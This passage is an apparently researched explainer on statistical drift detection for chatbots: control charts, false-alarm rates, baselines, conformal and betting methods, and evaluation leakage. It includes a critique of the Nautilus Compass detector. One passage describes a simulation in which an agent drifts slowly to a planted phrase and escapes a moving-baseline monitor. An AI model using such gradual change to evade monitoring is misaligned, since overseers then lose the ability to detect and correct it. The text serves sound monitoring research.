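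*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *y*ₜ − *k*), with *C*₀ = 0.

It raises an alarm when *C*ₜ exceeds a threshold *h*, which is often 5. The allowance *k* is usually half the change the builder wants to catch, so *k* = 0.5 suits a change of one standard deviation. Because the sum cannot fall below zero, a long normal stretch does not build up a deficit that later drift would first have to cancel.

Suppose normal drift scores have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and a change begins at turn 5 of a conversation.

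| Turn | Drift score | Standardised | Mean of last 5 | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.8 | – | 0.16 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.8 | – | −0.03 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.2 | – | 0.01 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.18 | −0.2 | – | −0.03 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.28 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.39 | 1.9 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 1.1 | 1.04 | 0.78 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 0.42 | 2.2 | 1.52 | 1.06 | 5.1 |
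| 10 | 0.33 | 1.3 | 1.46 | 1.11 | 5.9 |

At turn 7, for example, the CUSUM is 1.4 + 1.9 − 0.5 = 2.8. No single score comes near 3, so the fixed threshold never raises an alarm. The other three rules raise one at turn 9, a detection delay of four turns.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the rules by their average run length, the average number of observations until an alarm. The figures below are for versions that detect both rises and falls.

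| Lasting change, in standard deviations | Fixed threshold of 3 | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

EWMA and CUSUM are almost equally good, and both detect small changes far faster than the fixed threshold does. The fixed threshold is at least as fast at detecting a sudden collapse into gibberish, so engineers often run it alongside a CUSUM, according to the chapter.

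ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007, adjusts the length of its window to the data. After each turn, it tries splitting the window at different points into an older and a newer part. If the means of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it reports a change and drops the older part. The margin for chance depends on the lengths of the parts and on how much the scores vary. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ADWIN never raised an alarm because the program left out the term for this variation. Running a new detector on a few streams with an obvious change is a quick way to find such errors.

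### A hundred looks at one conversation

A detector that checks every turn has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose each turn of a stationary conversation has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, independently of the others. The chance of no alarm in 100 turns is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the detector raises at least one false alarm in 63% of such conversations.

If scores follow a bell curve, the fixed threshold of 3 gives a false alarm on 0.27% of turns and in 24% of 100-turn conversations. A detector that runs for an average of 465 turns before a false alarm will raise one in nearly a fifth of 100-turn conversations. To limit false alarms to 5% of these conversations, the rate per turn has to be 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.05%, which means raising the fixed threshold from 3 to about 3.5.

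*Who Drifted* (2026) monitored an LLM judge for changes in how it scores, using streams based on two datasets. A rolling z-test, which the paper calls the industry default, makes no allowance for repeated looks. It raised false alarms on 75% of the streams without drift from one dataset and 67% from the other.

### When turns depend on each other

The 63% figure is calculated as if turns were independent, but a chatbot's reply depends on everything before it. For the fixed threshold, this dependence lowers the figure. In the extreme case, all turns of a conversation have the same score, so checking 100 turns is the same as checking one, and the false-alarm rate is 1%.

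Dependence between turns causes more false alarms in rules that accumulate evidence. If a user asks for a list, the next few replies may also be lists, and the resulting run of high scores looks like drift. Suppose the correlation between scores is 0.5 for neighbouring turns, 0.25 for turns two apart, and so on. The variance of a 20-turn mean is then 2.8 times what it would be with independent turns, so the 20 turns contain about as much information as seven independent ones. A threshold that should give a false alarm in 0.27% of checks gives one in about 7%. EWMA and CUSUM have the same problem, and the run lengths in the table would be much too optimistic.

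### Short baselines and baselines that contain drift

The table also assumes that the builder knows the normal mean and standard deviation. In practice both are estimates, and a few opening turns give poor ones. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, give the false-alarm rate per turn for a baseline of *w* turns and a threshold of *k* standard deviations:

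*P*(|*T*| > *k*√(*w*/(*w* + 1))),

where *T* follows Student's t-distribution with *w* − 1 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails. For *k* = 3, this gives 5.2% with a baseline of five turns, 1.9% with ten and 0.9% with twenty, compared with 0.27% if the builder knows the true values. These are averages over many conversations. If the five opening replies happen to be unusually alike, the threshold will be too tight for the rest of that conversation.

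An error in the baseline mean has the same effect on a CUSUM as a real change. When the mean is estimated from five independent turns, it is off by at least half a standard deviation in about a quarter of conversations. According to the table, an error of half a standard deviation causes a false alarm after about 38 turns on average, instead of 465.

Wider thresholds can compensate for the error in estimating a baseline from limited data. In one example in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the baseline has 100 observations. The EWMA's threshold multiplier, *L*, has to rise from 2.938 to 3.384 to give 90% confidence that the average run before a false alarm is at least 465 observations. Few chats have 100 normal turns to use as a baseline.

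A baseline that already contains drift causes the opposite error. Suppose half of the baseline turns have drifted upwards by two standard deviations. The baseline mean is then one standard deviation too high, and the spread is 1.41 times too large. Later turns with the same drift have an average standardised score of (2 − 1)/1.41 = 0.71 instead of 2. Each adds about 0.2 on average to a CUSUM instead of 1.5, so the alarm comes very late or not at all.

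Drift in the calibration set also makes a detector less sensitive, because the builder has to raise the threshold until the drifting conversations set off few alarms. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns even in the conversations meant to be stationary, and for most settings no threshold on accuracy kept false alarms to 5%.

### Where the baseline comes from

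A baseline from the same conversation removes differences between users and topics. Suppose the standard deviation of drift scores is 0.15 between conversation averages and 0.05 within a conversation. A rise of 0.15 is then three standard deviations above the conversation's own baseline. Against a baseline of other conversations, whose total spread is √(0.15² + 0.05²) = 0.158, the same rise is less than one standard deviation. But a baseline of other conversations can include thousands of turns and can reveal drift that was present from the start.

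A builder can combine the two by measuring how far each reply is from the conversation's own opening, then comparing this distance with the distances at the same turn in stationary conversations. This accounts for the user's habits and the normal change over a conversation. The detector still misses drift that is complete before the opening ends, as happened in some of the coding sessions.

A third option is to update the baseline continually, for example by always using the last 20 turns. Helm and colleagues tested fixed and moving baselines in a simulation of five agents based on GPT-4o-mini, which questioned each other while the correct answers to some questions changed. With a fixed baseline, the detector raised repeated alarms as the agents learned the new answers. With a moving baseline of 200 steps, it raised few alarms. The researchers then made one agent switch from its answers to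 a planted phrase. When the switch took 10 steps, the detector with the moving baseline caught it. When the switch took 800 steps, the scores stayed largely within the limits, even though the other agents suffered a lasting loss of accuracy.

Once *w* turns have passed since a sudden, lasting change, all *w* turns of the moving baseline come from after the change, and the alarm rate returns to its normal level. A CUSUM computed against the same moving baseline has this weakness too. Both methods may also never detect gradual change. If the score rises by 0.02 standard deviations per turn, it is always only 0.21 standard deviations above the mean of the previous 20 turns, even though it rises by two standard deviations over 100 turns.

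Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can accept all legitimate change and also catch every slow attack. Their proof for moving baselines assumes independent scores, but the scores in their simulation were not independent. They also computed each step's score using data from later steps, which a live detector could not do. Still, a moving baseline absorbs a lasting change regardless of these details, even without an attacker. A chatbot that becomes slightly more repetitive with every reply would escape detection by a moving baseline in the same way. Within a conversation, a moving baseline is therefore useful only for detecting sudden changes, alongside a fixed baseline.

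### Conformal p-values

The thresholds so far rely on a bell curve. Conformal p-values avoid this assumption by ranking a new score among scores from normal cases, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) describe in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. With *n* calibration scores, the p-value of a new score *s* is

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least *s*) / (*n* + 1).

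If the new case is normal, the chance that *p* is at most α is no more than α, for any α. For example, with 99 calibration conversations and one new normal one, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 5% chance of being among the top five, which is when *p* is at most 0.05. The number of calibration conversations also limits how strict the test can be. With 19 of them, *p* cannot be below 0.05, and a false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99.

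The argument fails if the builder also used these 99 conversations to design the detector, because they then tend to score lower than a new normal conversation.

The scores must also be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally probable. Successive turns violate this because repetition across turns is normally higher at turn 30 than at turn 3. Xie adds that users adapt their messages to the answers they have received, which makes later turns depend on earlier ones. A p-value that ranks the score at turn 30 among those from the first 20 turns of the same chat is therefore not guaranteed to be valid.

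Whole conversations are a better unit for calibration. As in the calibration procedure described earlier, each conversation is represented only by its highest score, which can be the highest value its CUSUM reaches. The turns within a conversation may depend on each other in any way, as long as the conversations themselves are exchangeable. With 99 calibration conversations, the threshold is their fifth-highest score. The detector can raise an alarm before a conversation ends, because a maximum that has passed the threshold cannot fall below it again. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to the whole conversation, however many times the detector checks it. However, the calibration conversations must be about as long as real ones, since longer conversations give the CUSUM more time to reach a high value.

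Bates and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration conversations and a target of 5%, about one builder in twenty will get a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 9%. Bates and colleagues also offer adjusted p-values that keep the rate within the target for most calibration sets, but detectors that use them catch somewhat fewer anomalies.

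They also warn against combining p-values that share a calibration set. Fisher's method, a standard way to test many p-values together, assumes they are independent. If a builder uses it to test 300 new conversations for any drift, and all 300 p-values come from the same 100 calibration conversations, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% has an actual error rate of about 20.5%.

### Betting against normal behaviour

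An analyst who keeps checking the data and stops when the result looks striking will find striking results too often. Statisticians call this problem optional stopping, and Xie recommends anytime-valid methods for it. These methods have guarantees that hold no matter how often the analyst checks the data or when the analyst stops.

The best-known approach is to bet against the claim that behaviour is normal. The detector starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and multiplies it at each turn by a payoff *L*ₜ. The payoffs must be fair, meaning that under normal behaviour the expected payoff, given all earlier turns, is at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α under normal behaviour is then at most α. For example, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, however long the conversation runs.

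For a drift score between 0 and 1 whose normal mean is at most μ₀, one fair payoff is

*L*ₜ = 1 + λ(*x*ₜ − μ₀),

where λ, between 0 and 1/μ₀, sets the size of the bet. If μ₀ is 0.2 and λ is 2, a score of 0.5 multiplies the money by 1.6 and a score of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.8. E-valuator, a method that *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes, uses another payoff. A second program rates a model's work after each step, and the money grows when the ratings are more typical of failed attempts than of successful ones.

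A single bet from the first turn is a poor way to find drift that begins at turn 60, because it may have lost most of its money by then. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, start a new bet with 1 unit at every turn and add up all the money:

*M*ₜ = *L*ₜ(*M*ₜ₋₁ + 1), with *M*₀ = 0.

Sounding the alarm when *M*ₜ ≥ 1/α guarantees an average of at least 1/α turns before a false alarm. With α = 0.05, the guarantee is only 20 turns, which is useless for a chat. To limit the false-alarm rate per conversation, the builder can divide 1 unit equally among all the bets. In a conversation of up to 100 turns, each bet starts with 0.01 units, and sounding the alarm when the total reaches 20 units keeps the false-alarm rate to at most 5%. This is the same as waiting until *M*ₜ reaches 2,000.

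The guarantee makes detection slower. Suppose the drift score is 0.5 from the first turn on. With λ = 2, *M*ₜ passes 20 at turn 5 but does not pass 2,000 until turn 15. With larger bets (λ = 4), it passes 2,000 at turn 9. If the normal standard deviation is 0.10, the CUSUM from the worked example would raise an alarm at turn 3, though its false-alarm rate depends on assumptions that the betting method does not require.

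Shin and colleagues applied their method to the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's points difference in each game. They assumed only that the difference was never above 80 and that its normal average was at most −1. The detector signalled an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned.

Chats are harder because the normal mean must hold at every turn, given all the earlier turns. If one list-like reply makes another more likely, the expected score after such a reply may be 0.3 even though the overall mean is 0.2. A bet against 0.2 is then no longer fair, and the guarantee fails. The builder has to choose a μ₀ high enough to cover these stretches, which makes real drift harder to detect. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) sets the payoff by comparing each new observation with a calibration set, so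 the builder doesn't have to choose a mean, but the calibration set must represent normal behaviour well.

In *Who Drifted*, a betting method for monitoring an LLM judge raised false alarms on about 3% of streams without using calibration data. When the judge became slightly more lenient, the method detected the change in 97% of streams from one dataset and 83% from the other. A calibrated Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, detected it in only 8% and 40% of those streams, respectively. But the study monitored one judge over a long stream of checks, and a chat is usually much shorter.

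### The smallest drop a detector can find

A short conversation limits every detector, and *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* derives the limit for a simple case. The detector records whether each answer is correct and raises an alarm when the share of correct answers in a window falls below a threshold. Let *p*₀ be the normal chance of a correct answer, *p*₁ the chance after a drop of δ = *p*₀ − *p*₁, and *n* the number of answers in the window. The share of correct answers has a standard deviation of σ₀/√*n* before the drop and σ₁/√*n* after it, where σ₀² = *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) and σ₁² = *p*₁(1 − *p*₁).

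To keep the chance of a false alarm at α, the threshold has to be

*c* = *p*₀ − *z*₁₋α σ₀/√*n*,

where *z*₁₋α is the point on the standard bell curve with a share 1 − α below it. To catch the drop with probability β, the threshold also has to be at least *z*_β standard deviations above the new mean:

*c* ≥ *p*₁ + *z*_β σ₁/√*n*.

Combining the two conditions gives

δ ≥ (*z*₁₋α σ₀ + *z*_β σ₁) / √*n*.

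For a normal accuracy of 80%, a window of 20 turns, a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, σ₀ is 0.40 and the two *z* values are 1.645 and 0.842. Because σ₁ depends on δ, finding δ takes some trial and error. If δ is 0.24, the new accuracy is 0.56 and σ₁ is 0.496, so the right-hand side is (0.658 + 0.418)/4.47 = 0.24, which matches δ. Accuracy therefore has to fall from 80% to 56% before the detector has an 80% chance of detecting the change.

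Pooling the same turns from several conversations increases *n*. In the second column of results, the 5% is divided among 67 looks, one at each turn from 34 to 100.

| Conversations pooled | Smallest drop, one look | Smallest drop, 67 looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

For 20 answers, the bell curve slightly underestimates the smallest detectable drop. Under the exact probabilities, an alarm at 13 or fewer correct answers has a false-alarm rate of 8.7%, so the threshold has to be 12, and the smallest detectable drop becomes 0.27. Positive dependence between turns raises this minimum further.

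A graded drift score contains more information than a right-or-wrong score. If its standard deviation σ stays the same after the change, the formula becomes δ ≥ (1.645 + 0.842)σ/√20, or 0.56σ, for one look. For 67 looks, the minimum rises to 0.90σ. Both values apply only if all 20 turns in the window come after the change.

Pooling works only if the conversations drift at about the same turn. It can show that a chatbot tends to deteriorate around turn 40, which may be enough to justify a fix, but it does not identify which users are affected.

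### How many stationary conversations are enough

A builder who sees no false alarm in a test may be tempted to report a rate of zero. But if the true false-alarm rate is *q*, the chance of no alarm in *n* independent stationary conversations is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This upper limit is 78% for 2 conversations, 22% for 12, and 5.03% for 58. It falls to 4.95% for 59, so a builder needs at least 59 stationary conversations without an alarm to support a rate below 5%, and at least 299 to support a rate below 1%. If one conversation in the test sets off an alarm, the number needed for 5% rises from 59 to 93.

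The builder has to fix the number of conversations in advance, since adding more until the result looks good is another case of optional stopping. The conversations must also be independent, so 59 chats by one user are not enough. The conversations have to be as long as real chats and come from the held-out test set.

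## When a detector is tuned on the data used to judge it

A detector looks better than it is if the builder tunes and tests it on the same conversations. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this mistake "double dipping" and show how large its effect can be.

In one study, volunteers had their brains scanned while they looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the scans to select the points in one brain region that responded differently under different conditions. They then split the scans into two halves, trained a program on one half and tested whether it could identify the volunteer's task and the kind of object from the other. It got each right more than 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers replaced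 the scans with random numbers, the results were equally good.

The researchers split the data into halves only after using all of it to select the points, so the selected points already agreed by chance across both halves. When they selected the points without the test half, accuracy on random numbers fell to about 50%. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, while accuracy for the object fell to about 75%. The original finding about the judgement was therefore an artefact, and the one about the object was real but exaggerated, which readers could not have told from the original figures. Of 134 brain-scan studies published in five leading journals in 2008, 57 contained at least one analysis with this flaw.

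### How test data get into a detector

Machine learning researchers usually call this leakage, a false link between a program's inputs and the right answers that comes from how researchers collected or prepared the data. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of it affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Complex models had seemed to predict civil wars far better than a decades-old statistical method, but the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks.

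The most familiar form of data leakage in drift detection is choosing the threshold on the test set. Suppose a score is unrelated to drift, and the builder tries every threshold on 50 drifted and 50 normal conversations. Any threshold would be right 50% of the time on new conversations, but the best one would be right on about 56% of the test conversations. With ten conversations of each kind, the figure is about 62%. This leakage does not affect the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold.

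Choosing the measures after seeing which conversations went wrong affects the AUC. A builder may notice that several failed conversations mention lighthouses and add a count of the word "lighthouse". The count will catch those conversations and probably few others. Some builders also add the missed conversations to the detector as examples of drift. The test then measures whether the detector recognises conversations it already contains.

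Test conversations can also influence a detector without their labels. Many detectors project embeddings onto the directions along which the data vary most, and a builder may compute these directions from all conversations, including the test set. Suppose drift moves an embedding by a distance Δ in one direction. If a share *p* of the replies have drifted, this adds *p*(1 − *p*)Δ² to the variance in that direction. That is 0.25Δ² in a test set that is half drifted, but only about 0.01Δ² if one reply in 100 has drifted. The projection may therefore pick up the drift in the test set and miss it in real use. Fitting the projection with the test labels is worse. As Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out, a flat boundary can always separate two groups perfectly if there are 100 cases with 100 measurements each, even if both groups come from the same distribution. Most embeddings have more than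 100 dimensions, so the same can happen with 100 labelled replies.

Data also leaks when the builder splits individual turns, rather than whole conversations, between training and testing. If the only conversation about lighthouses has drifted, a program can learn to associate lighthouses with drift and classify the remaining turns correctly from the topic alone. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that was meant to predict gene mutations in new patients but trained and tested on different images of the same patients. Treating related turns as independent also makes results look more precise than they are. Lazic (2010) describes this problem for repeated measurements of the same subject in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*. Suppose 20 conversations have 50 turns each, and any two turns in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.3. The average over all 1,000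 turns is then only as precise as an average over 1,000/(1 + 49 × 0.3), or about 64, independent turns.

Finally, one LLM judge may supply both the drift score and the labels that say which conversations drifted. A high AUC then shows mainly that the judge is consistent. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a similar problem in a medical study, which predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether patients took drugs for it. The labels should therefore come from a source other than that judge.

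The length of a conversation can reveal its label. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.99 for classifying conversations, which fell to between 0.65 and 0.70 when the comparison included only conversations of equal length. Length-matched filler removes the same confound from an experiment.

### The best of many useless measures

The effect of choosing among measures is easy to calculate. A measure that has nothing to do with drift has an AUC of 0.5 on average, but in any one test it will be somewhat higher or lower. For *m* drifted and *n* normal cases, the standard deviation of its AUC is

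√((*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*)).

With 50 cases of each kind, the AUC of a useless measure has a standard deviation of √(101/30,000), or 0.058. A builder who tries *N* independent useless measures and keeps the best can expect an AUC of about 0.5 + 0.058*e*, where *e* is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected best AUC is about 0.61 for 20 measures (*e* = 1.87) and about 0.66 for 200 measures (*e* = 2.75).

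| Drifted and normal cases | Standard deviation of the AUC | Best of 20 | Best of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.132 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.058 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 500 and 500 | 0.018 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Trying 20 measures takes little effort, since combining four phrase lengths with five window sizes gives 20 versions of Seq-Rep. These versions would be strongly correlated, so picking the best one would gain less than the table suggests.

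Combining measures inflates the result much more than choosing the best one. Suppose the builder takes 20 independent useless measures, reverses those that point the wrong way on the 100 cases, and adds them up. The sum will have an AUC of about 0.69 on these cases. With 200 measures, the AUC will be about 0.95, although both sums would score 0.5 on new conversations.

A large test set does not help if the number of measures grows with it. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label. They kept the measurements whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 strongest. It was right more than 63% of the time on both sets, but only 50% on fresh data. They had used the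 held-out set only to confirm which measurements to keep, which many people would consider good practice.

In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested the best-of-many effect on 250 real and synthetic recordings from a public archive, each with a single anomaly. One attempt at random scoring reached at least 90% of the AUC of the best of six real detectors on 4% of the recordings, while the best of 41 attempts did so on 60%. Lyu therefore recommends that researchers report a single run or disclose how many runs they made.

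Lyu also recommends precision-recall measures, which depend on the share of alarms that are correct. With these, the best of 41 random attempts succeeded on only 8% of the recordings. However, this protection against lucky results depends on anomalies being rare, and they made up only 0.34% of a typical recording. Random alarms are then almost always wrong, so scores vary little between attempts and picking the best one gains little. In a test set that is half drifted, random alarms are right half the time, so much of this protection is lost.

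### Nautilus Compass: from 0.51 to 0.92 on the same 100 prompts

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, May 2026) describes a drift detector for coding assistants such as Claude Code. The detector compares each user message with a list of short sentences called anchors. Positive anchors describe good working habits, such as loading a website to check that it works, and negative anchors describe mistakes, such as writing a secret key into a file. The score is the message's average cosine similarity to the three closest positive anchors minus its average similarity to the three closest negative ones, so a low score signals drift.

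To test the detector, Wang wrote 50 prompts in line with good habits and 50 that departed from them. The AUC on these prompts rose over four changes.

| Version of the detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Anchors are abstract maxims, such as "simplicity over cleverness" | 0.506 |
| Anchors rewritten as concrete tasks | 0.793 |
| Three closest anchors used in place of an average over all anchors | 0.794 |
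| Multilingual embedding program | 0.835 |
| Ten missed test prompts, reworded, added to the negative anchors | 0.923 |

Rewriting the anchors raised the AUC by 0.287, about five times the standard deviation of 0.058, so luck in choosing among a few versions cannot explain the gain. But Wang wrote both the anchors and the prompts, and rewrote the anchors to resemble prompts like these, so the gain may be smaller with other people's messages. Using the three closest anchors changed the order of fewer than two of the 2,500 pairs used to compute the AUC. The new embedding program added 0.042, about one standard error for an AUC of this size.

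The last change is the clearest case of circularity. The detector had misclassified 23 of the 50 bad prompts as good. Wang reworded ten of these more generally, added them as negative anchors and tested the detector on the original 100 prompts again. Those ten prompts account for a fifth of all pairs. If half of their pairs were in the wrong order before the change and none afterwards, the AUC would have risen by 0.10, more than the actual gain of 0.088. The whole improvement could therefore have come from the ten prompts Wang had reworded and added.

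Wang acknowledges this in a section on contamination, which describes 0.923 as an "in-set" number and presents the four changes as an illustration of which design decisions matter, not as an estimate of performance on new data. But elsewhere the paper calls the same 100 prompts "held-out". The detector's alert threshold of −0.032 is the value that best separates these prompts, and the reported accuracy of 84% is the best achievable on them. When users mark alerts as right or wrong, the software changes the anchors and accepts the new version only if its AUC on the 100 prompts rises by more than 0.005, which corresponds to 13 of the 2,500 pairs. Each accepted update can therefore fit the detector more closely to these prompts without necessarily improving its performance on other data.

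The abstract gives a different figure, an AUC of 0.83 on a held-out set of real messages labelled by an independent LLM judge. In the section on this set, Wang describes only how it was built and writes that the held-out numbers will follow, but the rest of the paper does not include them. The comparison with simpler methods uses the 100 written prompts again, and Wang lists the lack of a long-term study of real users' sessions as a limitation. The abstract's 0.83 is close to the 0.835 in the table, but the paper does not connect the two. It also gives no number of test messages or margin of error for the held-out result, which therefore has no support in the paper.

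The messages in the held-out set come from real sessions, and Wang froze the file with a warning never to tune the anchors on it. But the set contains only messages that the judge labelled as clearly good or clearly bad. It leaves out neutral messages, which could also trigger alarms when a detector is in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the same flaw in a study of autism that excluded borderline cases, which are usually the hardest to diagnose.

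Chance variation affected the comparison with simpler methods. Random scores had an AUC of 0.441 on the 100 prompts, one standard deviation below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Wang measured the detector's improvement from 0.441 instead of 0.5, which makes the improvement look 0.06 larger. A generic list of bad behaviours, without the carefully written anchors, had an AUC of 0.748.

Even a sound AUC would not show that the detector detects drift, because it scores only the user's messages, not the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot begins to repeat itself while the user keeps asking ordinary questions, the score will not reflect the change. The test measures how well the detector separates careless requests from careful ones.

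In Wang's own sessions, about 80% of false alerts came from messages inserted by the software, such as tool notifications and reminders, which reached the detector through the same channel as the user's messages. Tuning on the 100 prompts could not have exposed this problem, because those prompts only imitate users. Wang added a filter that recognises most of the inserted messages by their markers.

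Wang also tested whether the alerts improve behaviour. Six models answered 20 bad prompts with and without an alert, and a seventh model rated the answers on four qualities from 0 to 1. The average rating rose by 0.010, which chance could easily explain. Resistance to inventing earlier agreements rose by 0.071, with a p-value below 0.05. But if the four qualities were independent and the alerts had no effect, there would still be a 19% chance of at least one p-value that low. The significance test also treats the 120 pairs of answers as independent, although they come from only 20 prompts. The result is a reason to run a larger experiment.

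### Flaws in older anomaly benchmarks

Engineers have tested anomaly detectors on data from servers, spacecraft and water plants for much longer than anyone has tested them on chats. Several of their standard tests turned out misleading, and a benchmark for drift could easily repeat their mistakes.

In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) solved 316 of the 367 series (86%) in a Yahoo collection, one of the most popular, with a single line of code. The line flags a point if the jump from the previous value exceeds a limit based on recent jumps. Wu and Keogh tuned its settings separately for each test series using the correct answers, so the 86% does not predict how well it would do on new series. But the result does show that many of the anomalies were obvious, so a complex detector's good score on this collection is weak evidence that the complexity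 is useful.

They found three other flaws. Some labels were wrong. In one series, the first part of a flat stretch was labelled anomalous and the rest normal. In some series, more than half of the test data were anomalous, which is unlike almost any real system. The third flaw was run-to-failure bias, where anomalies tend to occur near the end of a series because many recordings stop when the machine breaks down.

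Chats have a similar bias, since drift usually appears late in a conversation. Suppose every test conversation has 100 turns and drift begins at turn 60. A detector that returns only the turn number will have a perfect AUC for individual turns. A builder should therefore report how well trivial scores do, including the turn number, reply length and a random number. If a new detector does not clearly beat them, its results are not evidence that it detects drift.

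Even with good data, the scoring rule can reward guessing. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, analysed point adjustment, a rule many studies had adopted. If a detector flags any point in an anomalous stretch, the rule counts the whole stretch as detected. One correct flag therefore earns credit for every point in the stretch, while each false alarm counts as only one point. The rule still has a reasonable basis, since one alert is enough to make an operator look.

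Suppose conversations have 50 normal turns followed by 50 drifted ones, and a program raises alarms at random on 5% of turns. The chance that it flags at least one drifted turn is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Its F1 score is 0.94 with point adjustment and 0.09 without it. Counting whole conversations shows that the program is guessing, because it also raises an alarm in 92% of 50-turn conversations without drift.

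*Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) recounts that Kim, Choi and colleagues found that a random score, after point adjustment, beat every leading detector on data from two model water systems. Without the adjustment, an untrained neural network performed about as well as published detectors. They proposed counting an anomalous stretch as detected only if the detector flags more than a chosen percentage of its points. For drift, this would penalise a detector that raises one correct alarm and then stops, so the false-alarm rate per conversation and the detection delay are better measures.

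Researchers have partly addressed these criticisms. *PaAno* (2026), which presents a new detector, uses a corrected benchmark and drops point adjustment. It also uses measures that need no threshold, which removes one way to cheat. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) found that random predictions still score well on some widely used measures, and recommends repeating such checks as new detectors appear. According to *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection*, a review from October 2026, the field still has no generally accepted standard of evaluation.

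### Remedies and what they cost

The first remedy is to divide the data by the units the detector must generalise to. At a minimum, no conversation should be split between the design data and the test set. If the builder claims the detector works on new topics and new models, the test set must contain topics and models absent from the design data. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend a version of this called block cross-validation, which keeps related cases together.

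Such splits use up data quickly. Suppose a collection covers 20 topics and five models equally, and the builder holds out four topics and one model. Only 4% of the conversations combine a held-out topic with the held-out model, and 64% have neither. The remaining 32% have one but not the other, so the builder can't use them for design or for the strictest test. They can still show whether a new topic or a new model causes more trouble.

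Nested cross-validation makes better use of a small collection. The builder divides the conversations into five groups and sets one aside. A program chooses the measures and the threshold by cross-validation among the other four groups, then tests the result on the group set aside. This is repeated until each group has been set aside once, so each conversation is used once to test a detector it did not influence. With 20 candidate detectors, this takes 20 × 4 × 5, or 400, trial runs.

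The result applies to the procedure for building a detector, since each round may choose a different detector. The method also covers only choices that a program makes, so if the builder thought of counting lighthouses after reading all the conversations, every round includes that idea. Ordinary cross-validation is weaker still. Dwork and colleagues note that it would not have prevented the false 63% in their simulation, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the measurements and to check the final classifier.

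The builder can set aside a frozen test set before design begins and use it only once. This also guards against the builder's own choices being fitted to the test data. Şenol, whose experiment the next section describes, fixed the protocol in advance. It is better still for someone else to keep the test set, as the organisers of machine-learning competitions do.

A frozen test set can be used for only one fair evaluation. If the builder improves the detector in response to a disappointing result, the old test set becomes design data and the new version needs fresh conversations. The set also goes out of date when the chatbot's model changes. A builder who cannot obtain a new set each time should at least report how often the old one was used, so that readers can estimate how much the results are inflated.

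Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, which permits many tests on the same held-out conversations. The builder has no direct access to these conversations and instead requests averages, such as the detector's false-alarm rate, from a program called Thresholdout. The program computes each average on both the training set and the held-out set. If the two values differ by less than a tolerance with random noise added, it returns only the training value. Otherwise, it returns the held-out value with noise added and counts this towards a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, it returns no more values. The builder learns so little about the held-out set that it is hard to fit a detector to it, even by accident.

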